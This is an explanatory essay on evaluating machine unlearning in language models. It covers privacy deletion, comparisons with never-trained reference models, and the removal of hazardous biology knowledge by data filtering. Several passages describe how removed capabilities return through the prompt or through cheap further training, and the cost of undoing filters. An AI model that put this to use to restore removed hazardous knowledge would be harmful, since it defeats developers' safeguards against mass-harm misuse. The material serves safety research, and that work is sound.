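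An average can also match the reference when the answers on individual facts don't. Suppose the unlearned and never-trained models both answer 53 of the 157 questions correctly, but the unlearned model gets ten right that no never-trained model does, and misses ten that they usually get. Its share above the never-trained model is zero, yet it may have kept ten people's data. For this reason, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, criticize evaluations that average over random examples. They chose especially vulnerable examples and tested each one separately. On short Wikipedia passages, their attack detected up to 54 percent of the deleted passages while wrongly flagging 1 percent of those the model had never seen.

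### When retraining is impossible

An evaluator who has to use a substitute for the never-trained model should say whether the substitute probably scores too high or too low. A reference score that is too low makes legitimate inference look like residual memorization, while one that is too high hides memorization that unlearning failed to remove.

A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training, cannot have learned from it. But it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards, including retained documents that would have helped it infer the answer, so it will usually score too low. In the four-option example, if a checkpoint scored 28 percent where a real never-trained model would have scored 34, the share recovered would rise from 20 to 33 percent. No such checkpoint exists if the relevant documents were spread throughout training.

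A smaller model retrained without the forget set is trained on the right documents but is less able to connect them, so it will also tend to score too low on facts that take some reasoning. Training models of several sizes would show whether the score rises with size, but extending the trend to a much larger model is a guess.

If the forget set was introduced during fine-tuning, repeating only that stage without it is practical and usually gives a good reference model. But if the base model already learned the same facts in pretraining, the reference model retains them and scores too high.

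Invented facts allow an exact comparison, but the result may not carry over to real facts. If invented facts are as easy to remove as the random birthdays were, a method's recovery score will be too favourable. Maini and colleagues describe TOFU's reliance on fine-tuned facts as a limitation they deliberately accepted in exchange for control and low cost.

Some researchers base the reference on other examples instead of another model. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) record an image classifier's average predictions for pictures it never trained on, then train it to respond the same way to deleted pictures of the same classes. The original model still carries the influence of the deleted pictures, but they argue that averaging over unseen ones dilutes it, and a comparison with a retrained model supported this for randomly chosen deletions. For the woman's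 country, a reference based on similar people outside the training data would be too low, for the same reason as one based on made-up employees.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses no reference model. It tests whether the unlearned model's outputs on the deleted examples still show statistical dependence created by training on them. This test could detect that the examples left a trace, but it would not measure how often a never-trained model would name the country.

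### Relative thresholds and absolute ceilings

A relative threshold limits how far the unlearned model's accuracy may exceed the never-trained model's, for example by no more than 5 points. An absolute ceiling caps the unlearned model's accuracy at a fixed level, regardless of what a never-trained model would score.

In the four-option example, the never-trained model scores 34 percent, so it would fail a ceiling of 30 percent. To pass, a developer who had perfectly deleted the forget set would also have to remove knowledge the model was meant to keep, or suppress answers. If the ceiling were 50 percent, a model that scored 48 would pass despite keeping almost half of what the forget set added. It would fail under a relative threshold of 5 points.

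Sampling error affects both kinds of limit. If the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that the model is below an absolute ceiling, a result of 40 percent on 157 questions is enough only for a ceiling above about 46 percent. For a relative threshold, the same result is enough only if the permitted excess is about 15 points or more. (This checks only for an excess, so a model that scored far below the never-trained one would pass. An evaluator who also counts excessive forgetting as a failure needs a lower limit too.)

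When models get better at inference, an unlearned model can start to pass a relative threshold but fail an absolute ceiling. Suppose letting all the models reason at length raises the never-trained model's score from 34 to 55 percent and the unlearned model's from 40 to 57. The excess falls from 6 points to 2, so the unlearned model now passes a relative threshold of 5 points, but its score now exceeds an absolute ceiling of 50 percent.

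## What privacy deletion requires when the fact can be inferred

When a person asks a developer to delete her data, the choice between a relative threshold and an absolute ceiling depends on what the deletion should protect her from. Researchers who work on differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one person's data, have argued about this since before language models existed.

### Smoking and cancer

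Suppose a study of medical records finds that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that Mr. S, aged 40, is a smoker can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* to argue that the study did not violate his privacy. Researchers established the link before he was born, so his records can't have contributed to it. They write that calling the conclusion a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

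Bun and colleagues were replying to a 2020 US census paper that used names and addresses to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census statistics as with the older kind, and the paper concluded that the new method might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues answer that the method worked as intended. It hides each person's census answers and preserves the statistical relationship between name, place and ethnicity.

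Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, made the same distinction in 2016 in comments on a blog post by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He wrote that the method conceals data that comes from each individual, not data about each individual. *SoK*, by Tschantz, Sen and Datta, summarizes a longer argument he had published that August. In it, he called protection against inference "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten, and questioned whether it is a form of privacy. He suggested that people should perhaps expect privacy only for data they own.

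The two sides compare different beliefs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider gives a woman a 10 percent chance of having a certain illness, then raises it to 25.2 percent after reading a study that includes her record. The figure would have been 25 percent if the study had left her out. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the traditional approach as comparing beliefs before and after the study, which puts her privacy loss at 15.2 percentage points. Comparing beliefs with and without her record puts it at 0.2 points. The paper objects to the before-and-after comparison because it counts learning even general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a privacy violation.

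Testing an unlearned model against one never trained on the record relies on the same comparison as differential privacy, between results with and without that record. Anyone who uses this test for deletion therefore also accepts differential privacy's position that inferring a fact about someone is not a privacy violation if the fact could be inferred without their record.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no method of publishing useful statistics can guarantee that an outsider learns nothing new about a particular person, regardless of what the outsider already knows. For example, someone who knows that a woman earns exactly twice her town's average salary can work out her salary from an accurate figure for the average, even if she wasn't surveyed.

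### The objection from harm

The opposing view is that a correct inference about a person's health harms her whatever its source. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang note that differential privacy doesn't count learning about one record from other people's records as a violation. They argue that such inferences can disclose private information if they are accurate enough.

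Mittal gave the example of a genetic database, where removing one person's genome may not keep her traits secret if a close relative's genome remains. McSherry replied that her genome is not really her secret alone, and that it is an ethical question whether she may suppress a relative's contribution to protect it.

Tschantz and colleagues work out what differential privacy limits when, for example, a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, both answer a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's answer could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. But if Ada's genes had been different, Byron's genes and answer might have been different too, so the factor could be as large as e^(2ε). With ε = 0.1, the limits are about 1.11 and 1.22. Deleting Ada's answer still leaves Byron's, which is evidence about her.

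This remaining evidence can be strong when there are many relatives or many similar strangers. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a model that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If researchers had trained it with differential privacy, one person's refusal to take part would have made almost no difference to the model, and anyone with her photograph could still use the model on her. To protect herself, she would have to persuade other people not to take part.

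Inference looks harmless in the smoking example partly because the conclusion is vague, already public and useful to the smoker. When a model infers a particular woman's illness with 90 percent confidence, the conclusion is specific, private and of no use to her. The resulting harm shows that deleting her record was not enough to protect her, but not that the developer failed to delete it.

### What access to the model adds

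If an outsider could have inferred the fact without the model, the model adds little to the harm. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much it adds. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from Texas hospitals to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Their attacker knew the other details in 10,000 of those records and tried to identify the Hispanic patients, who made up about 28 percent.

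One version of the attacker has no access to the network and predicts ethnicity from a separate sample of complete records, a method called imputation. A second has the same sample and can also query the network, and a third can also see the network's internal activations. Each picks the 100 patients it considers most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of correct picks.

| Complete records in the attacker's sample | No access to the network | Can query it | Can see inside it |
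|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

With 5,000 records, being able to see inside the network made no clear difference, since results varied by 4 or 5 points between runs. With only 50, the attacker with access was right half the time, while the one without it did slightly worse than picking at random. Access partly made up for what the attacker didn't know about the population.

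Census records gave a similar result. Attackers looking for Asian respondents, about 6 percent of the total, were right 87 to 91 percent of the time with 5,000 records, whatever their access to the model. With 500 records, the attacker without access was right 25 percent of the time, and the one who could see inside the model was right 85 percent of the time. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the results without access were erratic: 55 percent with 50 records but only 25 percent with 500.

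Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether deletion protects the patients who seemed to need it. These were Hispanic patients whom imputation would have classed as non-Hispanic but whom the attack from inside the network identified with high confidence. There were 38.6 of them on average. Jayaraman and Evans removed their records and retrained the network from scratch. Even this perfect deletion left most of them exposed in the same way (23.4 on average), and an average of 10.8 other patients became exposed.

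It may not have protected all of the remaining 15 patients either. The researchers had selected them for their high scores on one network, so some would probably have scored lower after any retraining. The attack was also often wrong, since only about half of the patients it flagged in this group were Hispanic.

Training the network with differential privacy did not help. When the attacker had 5,000 records and relied on the network's activations alone, 49 percent of its picks were right among patients in the training data and 48 percent among patients outside it. Yet for an attacker with only 50 records, the same attack scored 46 percent, against 24 percent for imputation. The difference of 1 point measures what being in the training data cost a patient, and the difference of 22 points measures what access to the network gave the attacker. (The two figures assume different samples, so they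 aren't strictly comparable.)

The network in these experiments had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its only output was a prediction about surgery. A language model contains a lot of knowledge about the population and can state its conclusion in words, so a user might gain as much from asking it ordinary questions as these attackers gained from the network's activations. But a user who can't get an answer from one language model can usually try another, so a fair baseline for a current model would be an outsider with public statistics, a search engine and the other models on the market.

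### A patient whose records are gone

Bogen and colleagues give an example in which a model retrained without a patient's records still infers her health from similar people's records and a prompt that gives her address and demographic details. This is a hard case for the with-and-without comparison because the retrained model has never been trained on her records, so it can't fail a comparison with a never-trained model.

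Bogen and colleagues think this may be acceptable if her complaint was that the developer used her data without consent. They add that the training data and the prompt must both have been processed with proper consent. Whoever typed her address into the prompt probably didn't ask for her consent.

They also distinguish between a system that stores an inference and a model that can only make one. If an assistant infers her illness and saves it in a customer profile, the developer has created new data about her, and she may expect the developer to delete it. If the model infers her illness only when someone supplies her details, there is no entry to delete, and suppressing the output is the more suitable remedy.

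Suppressing only correct statements about a person's health would require the developer to keep her true diagnosis on file. A general rule against inferring the health of any named private person avoids this. It also covers people who never made a deletion request, so a refusal doesn't reveal who did. But the rule would hinder a doctor with a legitimate question about a patient unless the developer made an exception.

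When the developer has used approximate unlearning instead of retraining, an evaluator also has to check whether the answer comes from the deleted record. Bun and colleagues point out that a statistical prediction changes when its inputs change, for instance when someone moves across the country. The evaluator could therefore keep the patient's name in the prompt but replace her other details with a stranger's. If the model inferred the diagnosis from those details, its answer should change, whereas a remembered diagnosis would tend to stay the same.

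Suppose, with invented figures, that a never-trained model names her illness 70 percent of the time when given her real details and 14 percent of the time when given the stranger's. An unlearned model that scores 72 and 15 shows little sign of having kept her record. One that scores 72 and 60 probably has kept something, even though its first score is the same. The evaluator needs the never-trained model's scores here too, because a name can be a clue to someone's age or ethnicity.

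### Rules about records and rules about outputs

Deletion rights in Europe and California mainly concern data that a company holds. When a fact can be inferred, rules about what a system shows or concludes about a person are more relevant.

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives a person the right to have her personal data erased on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which in McSherry's terms includes data about her as well as data from her. Triantafillou and colleagues class deleting user data for privacy as untraining, which means removing the influence of listed examples. That fits a request to delete one file, but a request under Article 17 could cover more.

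If the employer's newsletter identifies the woman who cycles to the Lisbon office, its item about her commute is also her personal data. She could ask the developer to erase her file, any near-copies of the file, and the newsletter item, although the developer might have grounds to refuse. If the request succeeds, the right reference is a model that never saw any of these documents. In the invented figures used earlier, also leaving out the newsletter reduced the never-trained model's rate of naming Portugal from 90 to 15 percent. A broader request can therefore give her much of the protection she wants without changing the standard for unlearning.

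The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data to be anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model itself, but it still applies to personal data that a company processes when using the model.

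This test is about people whose data went into the model, so it clearly covers the phone number in the woman's file. It is less clear how it applies to a patient whose illness the model infers entirely from other people's records, since the training data contains nothing of hers to extract. The model's output about her can still be personal data, and a company that uses it would need a legal basis.

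European law on search engines focuses more on outputs. Bogen and colleagues discuss a 2019 ruling on Google by the EU's Court of Justice. If a person's request is justified, Google must remove the links from results for searches on her name throughout the EU, but it doesn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The measures must prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through such a search, or at least "seriously discourage" them. The person benefits even though the web pages stay online, so it is no defence that the information is available elsewhere.

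Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge the suppression of a model's outputs similarly, by whether the developer made a reasonable effort and how hard it still is to extract the information. Such a legal threshold would depend on an attacker's effort and would not require comparison with a never-trained model.

In California, inferences count as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of a consumer. However, the state's right to deletion applies to information the business collected from the consumer. A person may therefore have a right to see an inference about her without a clear right to have it deleted. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that the law doesn't cover a model's weights, but it doesn't settle whether a conclusion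 the model works out anew for each prompt already exists in the system.

### What a threshold would have to measure

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has deleted the records of 1,000 patients who all had some illness. Given their other details, the unlearned model names the right illness for 72 percent of them and a never-trained model for 70 percent. An outsider without access to either model gets 50 percent right. An evaluator could report any of three numbers:

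| Compared with | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model | 2 points | Influence of the deleted records |
| Outsider without the model | 22 points | What access to the model adds |
| Nothing | 72 percent | How often the model discloses an illness |

Someone who takes the differential privacy view would use the recovery formulas for a never-trained reference to set a limit on the 2 points. The developer can meet that limit by deleting the records properly.

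The 22 points correspond to the comparison Jayaraman and Evans made. Better deletion would lower them only to 20, because the never-trained model also has an advantage over the outsider. To lower them further, the developer would have to restrict access, suppress answers or remove other patients' data.

A person who counts every correct inference as a harm would want a ceiling on the 72 percent. The developer could bring that figure to zero by making the model refuse to answer, but a determined outsider would still infer the illness correctly for half of the patients. A ceiling far below 50 percent therefore protects patients mainly from people who wouldn't make the effort to infer it themselves. That protection can be worth having, but the developer shouldn't describe it as keeping the illness secret.

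For disclosure, the most defensible limit seems to be the outsider's success rate, because above that rate the model itself makes people easier to expose. The drawback is that this rate depends on what else is available. If a competitor releases a model that infers illnesses well, the outsider's rate rises and the limit loosens, even though the patients are worse off.

Average accuracy is a poor measure when the sensitive value is rare. If 5 percent of people have an illness, a model that predicts everyone is healthy is right 95 percent of the time but exposes nobody. Jayaraman and Evans therefore counted how many of only the attacker's most confident guesses were correct. Incorrect guesses matter too, because an employer who acts on a false inference about someone's health harms that person even though the model disclosed nothing about them.

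Random identifiers are much simpler. A never-trained model and an outsider both have practically no chance of giving the woman's phone number, so subtracting either one's score makes practically no difference. The threshold should be close to zero whatever view of inference the developer holds.

Bogen and colleagues note that a model might still generate a particular phone number after the developer has removed every document that contains it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. A number that appears without any connection to the woman discloses nothing about her, so the evaluator should test whether the model connects it with her name.

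If 1,000 people each have a number with seven random digits and the model gets one attempt per person, the expected number of lucky matches is 0.0001. A single correct answer would be strong evidence that the model has kept a deleted record or learned the number from a near-copy. At 10,000 attempts per person, the evaluator should expect one match by luck, so the evaluator has to specify how many attempts the threshold allows.

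A developer can't determine from the type of data which threshold applies. A work email address identifies one person, but a model can often infer it from the woman's name and her employer's email format. A rare diagnosis is a health attribute, yet her age and address may not help anyone infer it. If a never-trained model and an outsider both do no better than chance at guessing the diagnosis, its threshold should be as strict as the one for her phone number.

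## What removal of hazardous knowledge requires when the fact can be inferred

After a developer deletes a patient's records, comparing the model with a never-trained model shows whether those records still affect it. The purpose of removing knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, however, is to limit what users can do with the model. If a never-trained model could infer the dangerous facts from the rest of its training data, a model that matches it could too, so the match does not show that the removal succeeded.

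In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) distinguish privacy deletion from the removal of dangerous abilities, which they call content regulation. They criticize unlearning only as a method of content regulation.

### The argument for an absolute ceiling

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers remove hazardous knowledge to stop people from causing mass harm with a model's help.
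2. How much a model helps someone depends on what it can tell them or do for them, not on how it came to know it.
3. A model that never trained on the hazardous documents may still be able to infer enough to help.

If all three are true, a developer could produce a model that exactly matches a never-trained one and still not achieve the developer's purpose. The limit should therefore apply to what users can get from the model, regardless of how a never-trained model would score.

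The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is right about the harm, but the source of an answer does affect how easily a developer can block it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a model without the stored knowledge would have to reason at length in writing, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect. The third premise is empirical and probably becomes more plausible as models reason better.

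The conclusion leaves open how the developer should meet the ceiling. Perfect deletion might not be enough, as with the patients' records, so the ceiling is a requirement for the whole product, and unlearning may be only one of the ways to meet it.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a model has learned that a tiger is a big striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, by retraining if necessary. The model retains the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat" because it needs them for other animals. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

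"UnUnlearning" uses the term ununlearning for cases where knowledge that a model has lost, or never had, comes back through the prompt. This can happen even when a removed fact does not follow from the facts the model keeps. For example, a model that lacks the definition of a tiger can infer nothing about tigers from what it knows, but a user can supply the definition in the prompt.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough and that developers also have to filter prompts and answers. They admit that filters have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which idea is worth pursuing.

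The tiger example makes ununlearning look easier than it often is, because the missing definition is only a few words long. Someone who has to supply most of the knowledge gets less from the model, but may still get some help. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model explaining the difficult parts of instructions that a user got elsewhere but doesn't fully understand.

### School chemistry

A developer might remove the general knowledge too, but that could mean removing high school chemistry. Bogen and colleagues point out that high school chemistry implies the formulas of some toxic molecules. A developer can search for documents that are dangerous in themselves, but sometimes the danger comes from combining facts that are harmless separately and have many legitimate uses.

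The example is a strong objection to requiring that no dangerous conclusion follow from what a model knows, but a weaker one to ceilings in general. Bogen and colleagues note that a formula isn't enough to make a molecule, and that whether someone can make it depends partly on what they already know. They allow that the formula alone might be a risk if the molecule is dangerous enough. A developer could leave school chemistry in the model and set the ceiling on something closer to the harm, such as how much the model helps people complete a difficult task.

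### Models trained without hazardous biology

Hazardous biology is one of the few subjects for which never-trained models exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on data filtered to remove the subject. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final stage. In a looser version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and dropped 4.96 percent of all documents in that stage. The most compute-intensive filtering they tried added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

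On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98 percent of those close to hazardous knowledge, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The reference models' training data therefore lacked nearly all the text on the subject, along with a good deal of ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, a four-choice benchmark for hazardous knowledge. They first had to deal with shortcuts to the right answer. Always picking the longest option would get 46 percent right, against 25 percent for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw only the answer options. All three answered 405 of the questions correctly, or 31.8 percent of the test, and O'Brien and colleagues classed these as answerable by shortcuts.

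The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the last row, the researchers didn't present the options together. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 answerable by shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
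| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 with the options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On one broad test of academic knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9 percent, the strictly filtered one 43.2 percent and the more loosely filtered one 44.8 percent.

Estimates of how much hazardous knowledge the strict filter prevented depend on the test. On the 868 questions, the strictly filtered model beat guessing by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. When the options were scored separately, it did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues think models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the difference. The filtered model may also have used ordinary biology to rule out implausible options, or learned from documents the filter missed.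 These scores don't show how much each of the three explanations contributed.

The researchers gave the unfiltered model and the more loosely filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

Some of the "shortcut" questions do test knowledge of biology. If a model could answer them from the form of the options alone, filtering out biology should have made little difference, but the strict filter lowered the score by 24 points. A model that knows some biology can sometimes recognize the one true statement among four without seeing the question. By discarding all 405 questions, the researchers probably lost some evidence of knowledge.

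A maximum passing score on the full benchmark would therefore be hard to interpret. If it were 45 percent, the filtered models would pass, but a rule that picks the longest answer would fail even though it uses no knowledge of biology.

### Further training and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on biology papers close to the hazardous subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training run, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Because this training teaches the answers, resistance in a model that never read the papers means that it learns slowly.

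Training on unrelated Wikipedia text was a cleaner test, because such text could hardly teach the answers. It left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. The quick recovery suggests that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to undo this filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

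The filter gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, as one would expect from Shumailov and colleagues' argument. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defenses held up when models had the abstract and had also been trained further on hazardous text.

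The open-book result is weak evidence of how much a filtered model would help someone. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so a person who had the abstract wouldn't have needed the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can its user. A harder test would measure whether the model can explain or apply material that its user can't follow.

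### Why the never-trained model is still useful

The filtered models show what removal can achieve. If a regulator set a maximum score of 30 percent on the 868 questions, the strictly filtered model would fail with 34.7 percent, even though its developers had discarded one document in twelve.

Developers can also use the comparison with a never-trained model to choose a remedy, which they couldn't do from the unlearned model's score alone. If only the unlearned model exceeds the ceiling, better unlearning could solve the problem. If both models exceed it, the capability comes from the rest of the training data, and the developer needs a wider filter, suppression or restricted access.

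A ceiling on its own can also favour the wrong method. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Before any further training, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so it would have been the most likely to stay under a ceiling. But among models with 1.8 billion weights, the one with the most thorough filter needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model filtered by removing whole documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The RMU model's faster recovery suggests that much of the medical knowledge was still in its weights.

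### Filtering and larger models

A filter that works on a small model might fail on a large one that can infer more. Rathi and Radford tested this with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents, and its effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

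Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins, and measured how well each predicted the effects of changes to a protein. On viral proteins, the correlation score rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, and by 0.071 across the same range of filtered models. Filtered and unfiltered models improved equally on other proteins.

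Both papers describe filtering as more effective for larger models, meaning that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as size increases. The filtered models still improve with size, so they could eventually pass an absolute ceiling on capability even as the gap widens. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few in its prompt.

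The protein experiments also give some evidence on inference. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, and the models didn't readily make up the loss from related ones. But further training on data the filter had allowed raised the largest filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap of 0.091 remained. A ceiling on the score would register the filtered model's rise, while a comparison between equally trained models would register only the remaining gap. Training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact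 figures are uncertain.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether a large language model can reconstruct hazardous knowledge from harmless text, citing experiments in which models inferred a city's identity from scattered distances.

### What developers disclose about filtering

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. This preserved useful abilities and cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, leaving about two-thirds of that advantage.

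OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), according to the model card quoted by Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training.

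O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering in 2025 said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outside evaluators therefore can't use a filtered commercial model as a reference, because they don't know which documents the filter missed.

Anthropic has also tested GRAM, an alternative to filtering that could let a developer control access to particular capabilities. It has not applied GRAM to any Claude model, and it warns that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

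### Facts and skills

Fabien Roger argues for removing information from the weights because a new prompt can get around refusal training. He adds that removal would make a model with harmful aims less dangerous, because it would lack knowledge it needed to carry them out.

He considers filtering promising but difficult. The filter has to remove enough data that a large model can't guess the forbidden facts, without damaging its performance on related work. Experiments on small models don't fully predict how the filter will affect a large one, so the developer has to get the filter right before an expensive training run.

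Roger's argument is clearest for facts, because an evaluator can test them one by one, but he extends it to skills that depend on removable knowledge. In 2024, for example, he thought that a language model without the pattern for a recursive function (one that calls itself) could not rediscover it. This reasoning weakens as models get better at rediscovering such patterns.

Filtering for skills is also harder than filtering for facts. Rathi and Radford's classifier recognizes text about medicine, but a developer wants to remove any text that makes a model better at the unwanted task, including text about other subjects. They recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

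O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as toxicity. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents contains it, whereas a model can be toxic without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

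### What a threshold should measure

Most of the experiments above count correct answers to single questions. Such tests are easy to run, but their scores don't directly measure what someone can do with the model. A fairly small drop in accuracy on single facts can make a large difference to a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, a person relies on the model for each one, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the person succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If unlearning lowers the model's accuracy to 70 percent, the success rate falls to about 3 percent.

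The calculation is less reassuring if the person can check the model's answers or look up the steps it gets wrong. Then the model's overall accuracy matters less than whether it can supply the few steps that are hard to find elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues point out that one missing detail, harmless in itself, could be the only thing a user still needs.

A more direct measure is added help, which is how much better people do with the model than with a search engine alone. An evaluator could give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and assign them at random to different tools. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

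| Tools available | People who complete the task (percent) |
|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 |
| Search engine and never-trained model | 14 |
| Search engine and unlearned model | 15 |
| Search engine and original model | 30 |

The unlearned model gives 5 points of added help, and the never-trained model gives 4. Unlearning removed 15 of the 16 points that the forget set contributed, so it did very well by comparison with the never-trained model. But if the ceiling on added help is 3 points, both models fail. Deleting the same documents more thoroughly would lower the unlearned model's figure only to 4, so the developer would need another safeguard.

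Measuring added help sensibly allows the developer to leave school chemistry in the model, because a textbook fact that anyone can find in seconds adds almost nothing. The weakness, as with the outsider's success rate in the privacy case, is that including competitors' models raises the baseline and so lowers the measured help. An evaluator worried about this could keep the original search-engine baseline fixed.

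Developers' own risk criteria already refer to added help, though often in words rather than numbers. Bogen and colleagues quote an earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework, which treated a model as high risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. O'Brien and colleagues quote two statements from 2025: Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background, and Google expected that a later Gemini model might reach the company's critical level for "harmful novice uplift" (added help to beginners). None of these phrases specifies how many percentage points of added help would be too many.

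Measuring added help would also take large trials. With 50 volunteers in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the unlearned model's 5 points of added help would extend about 13 points either way. An evaluator would need roughly 680 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 10 and 15 percent.
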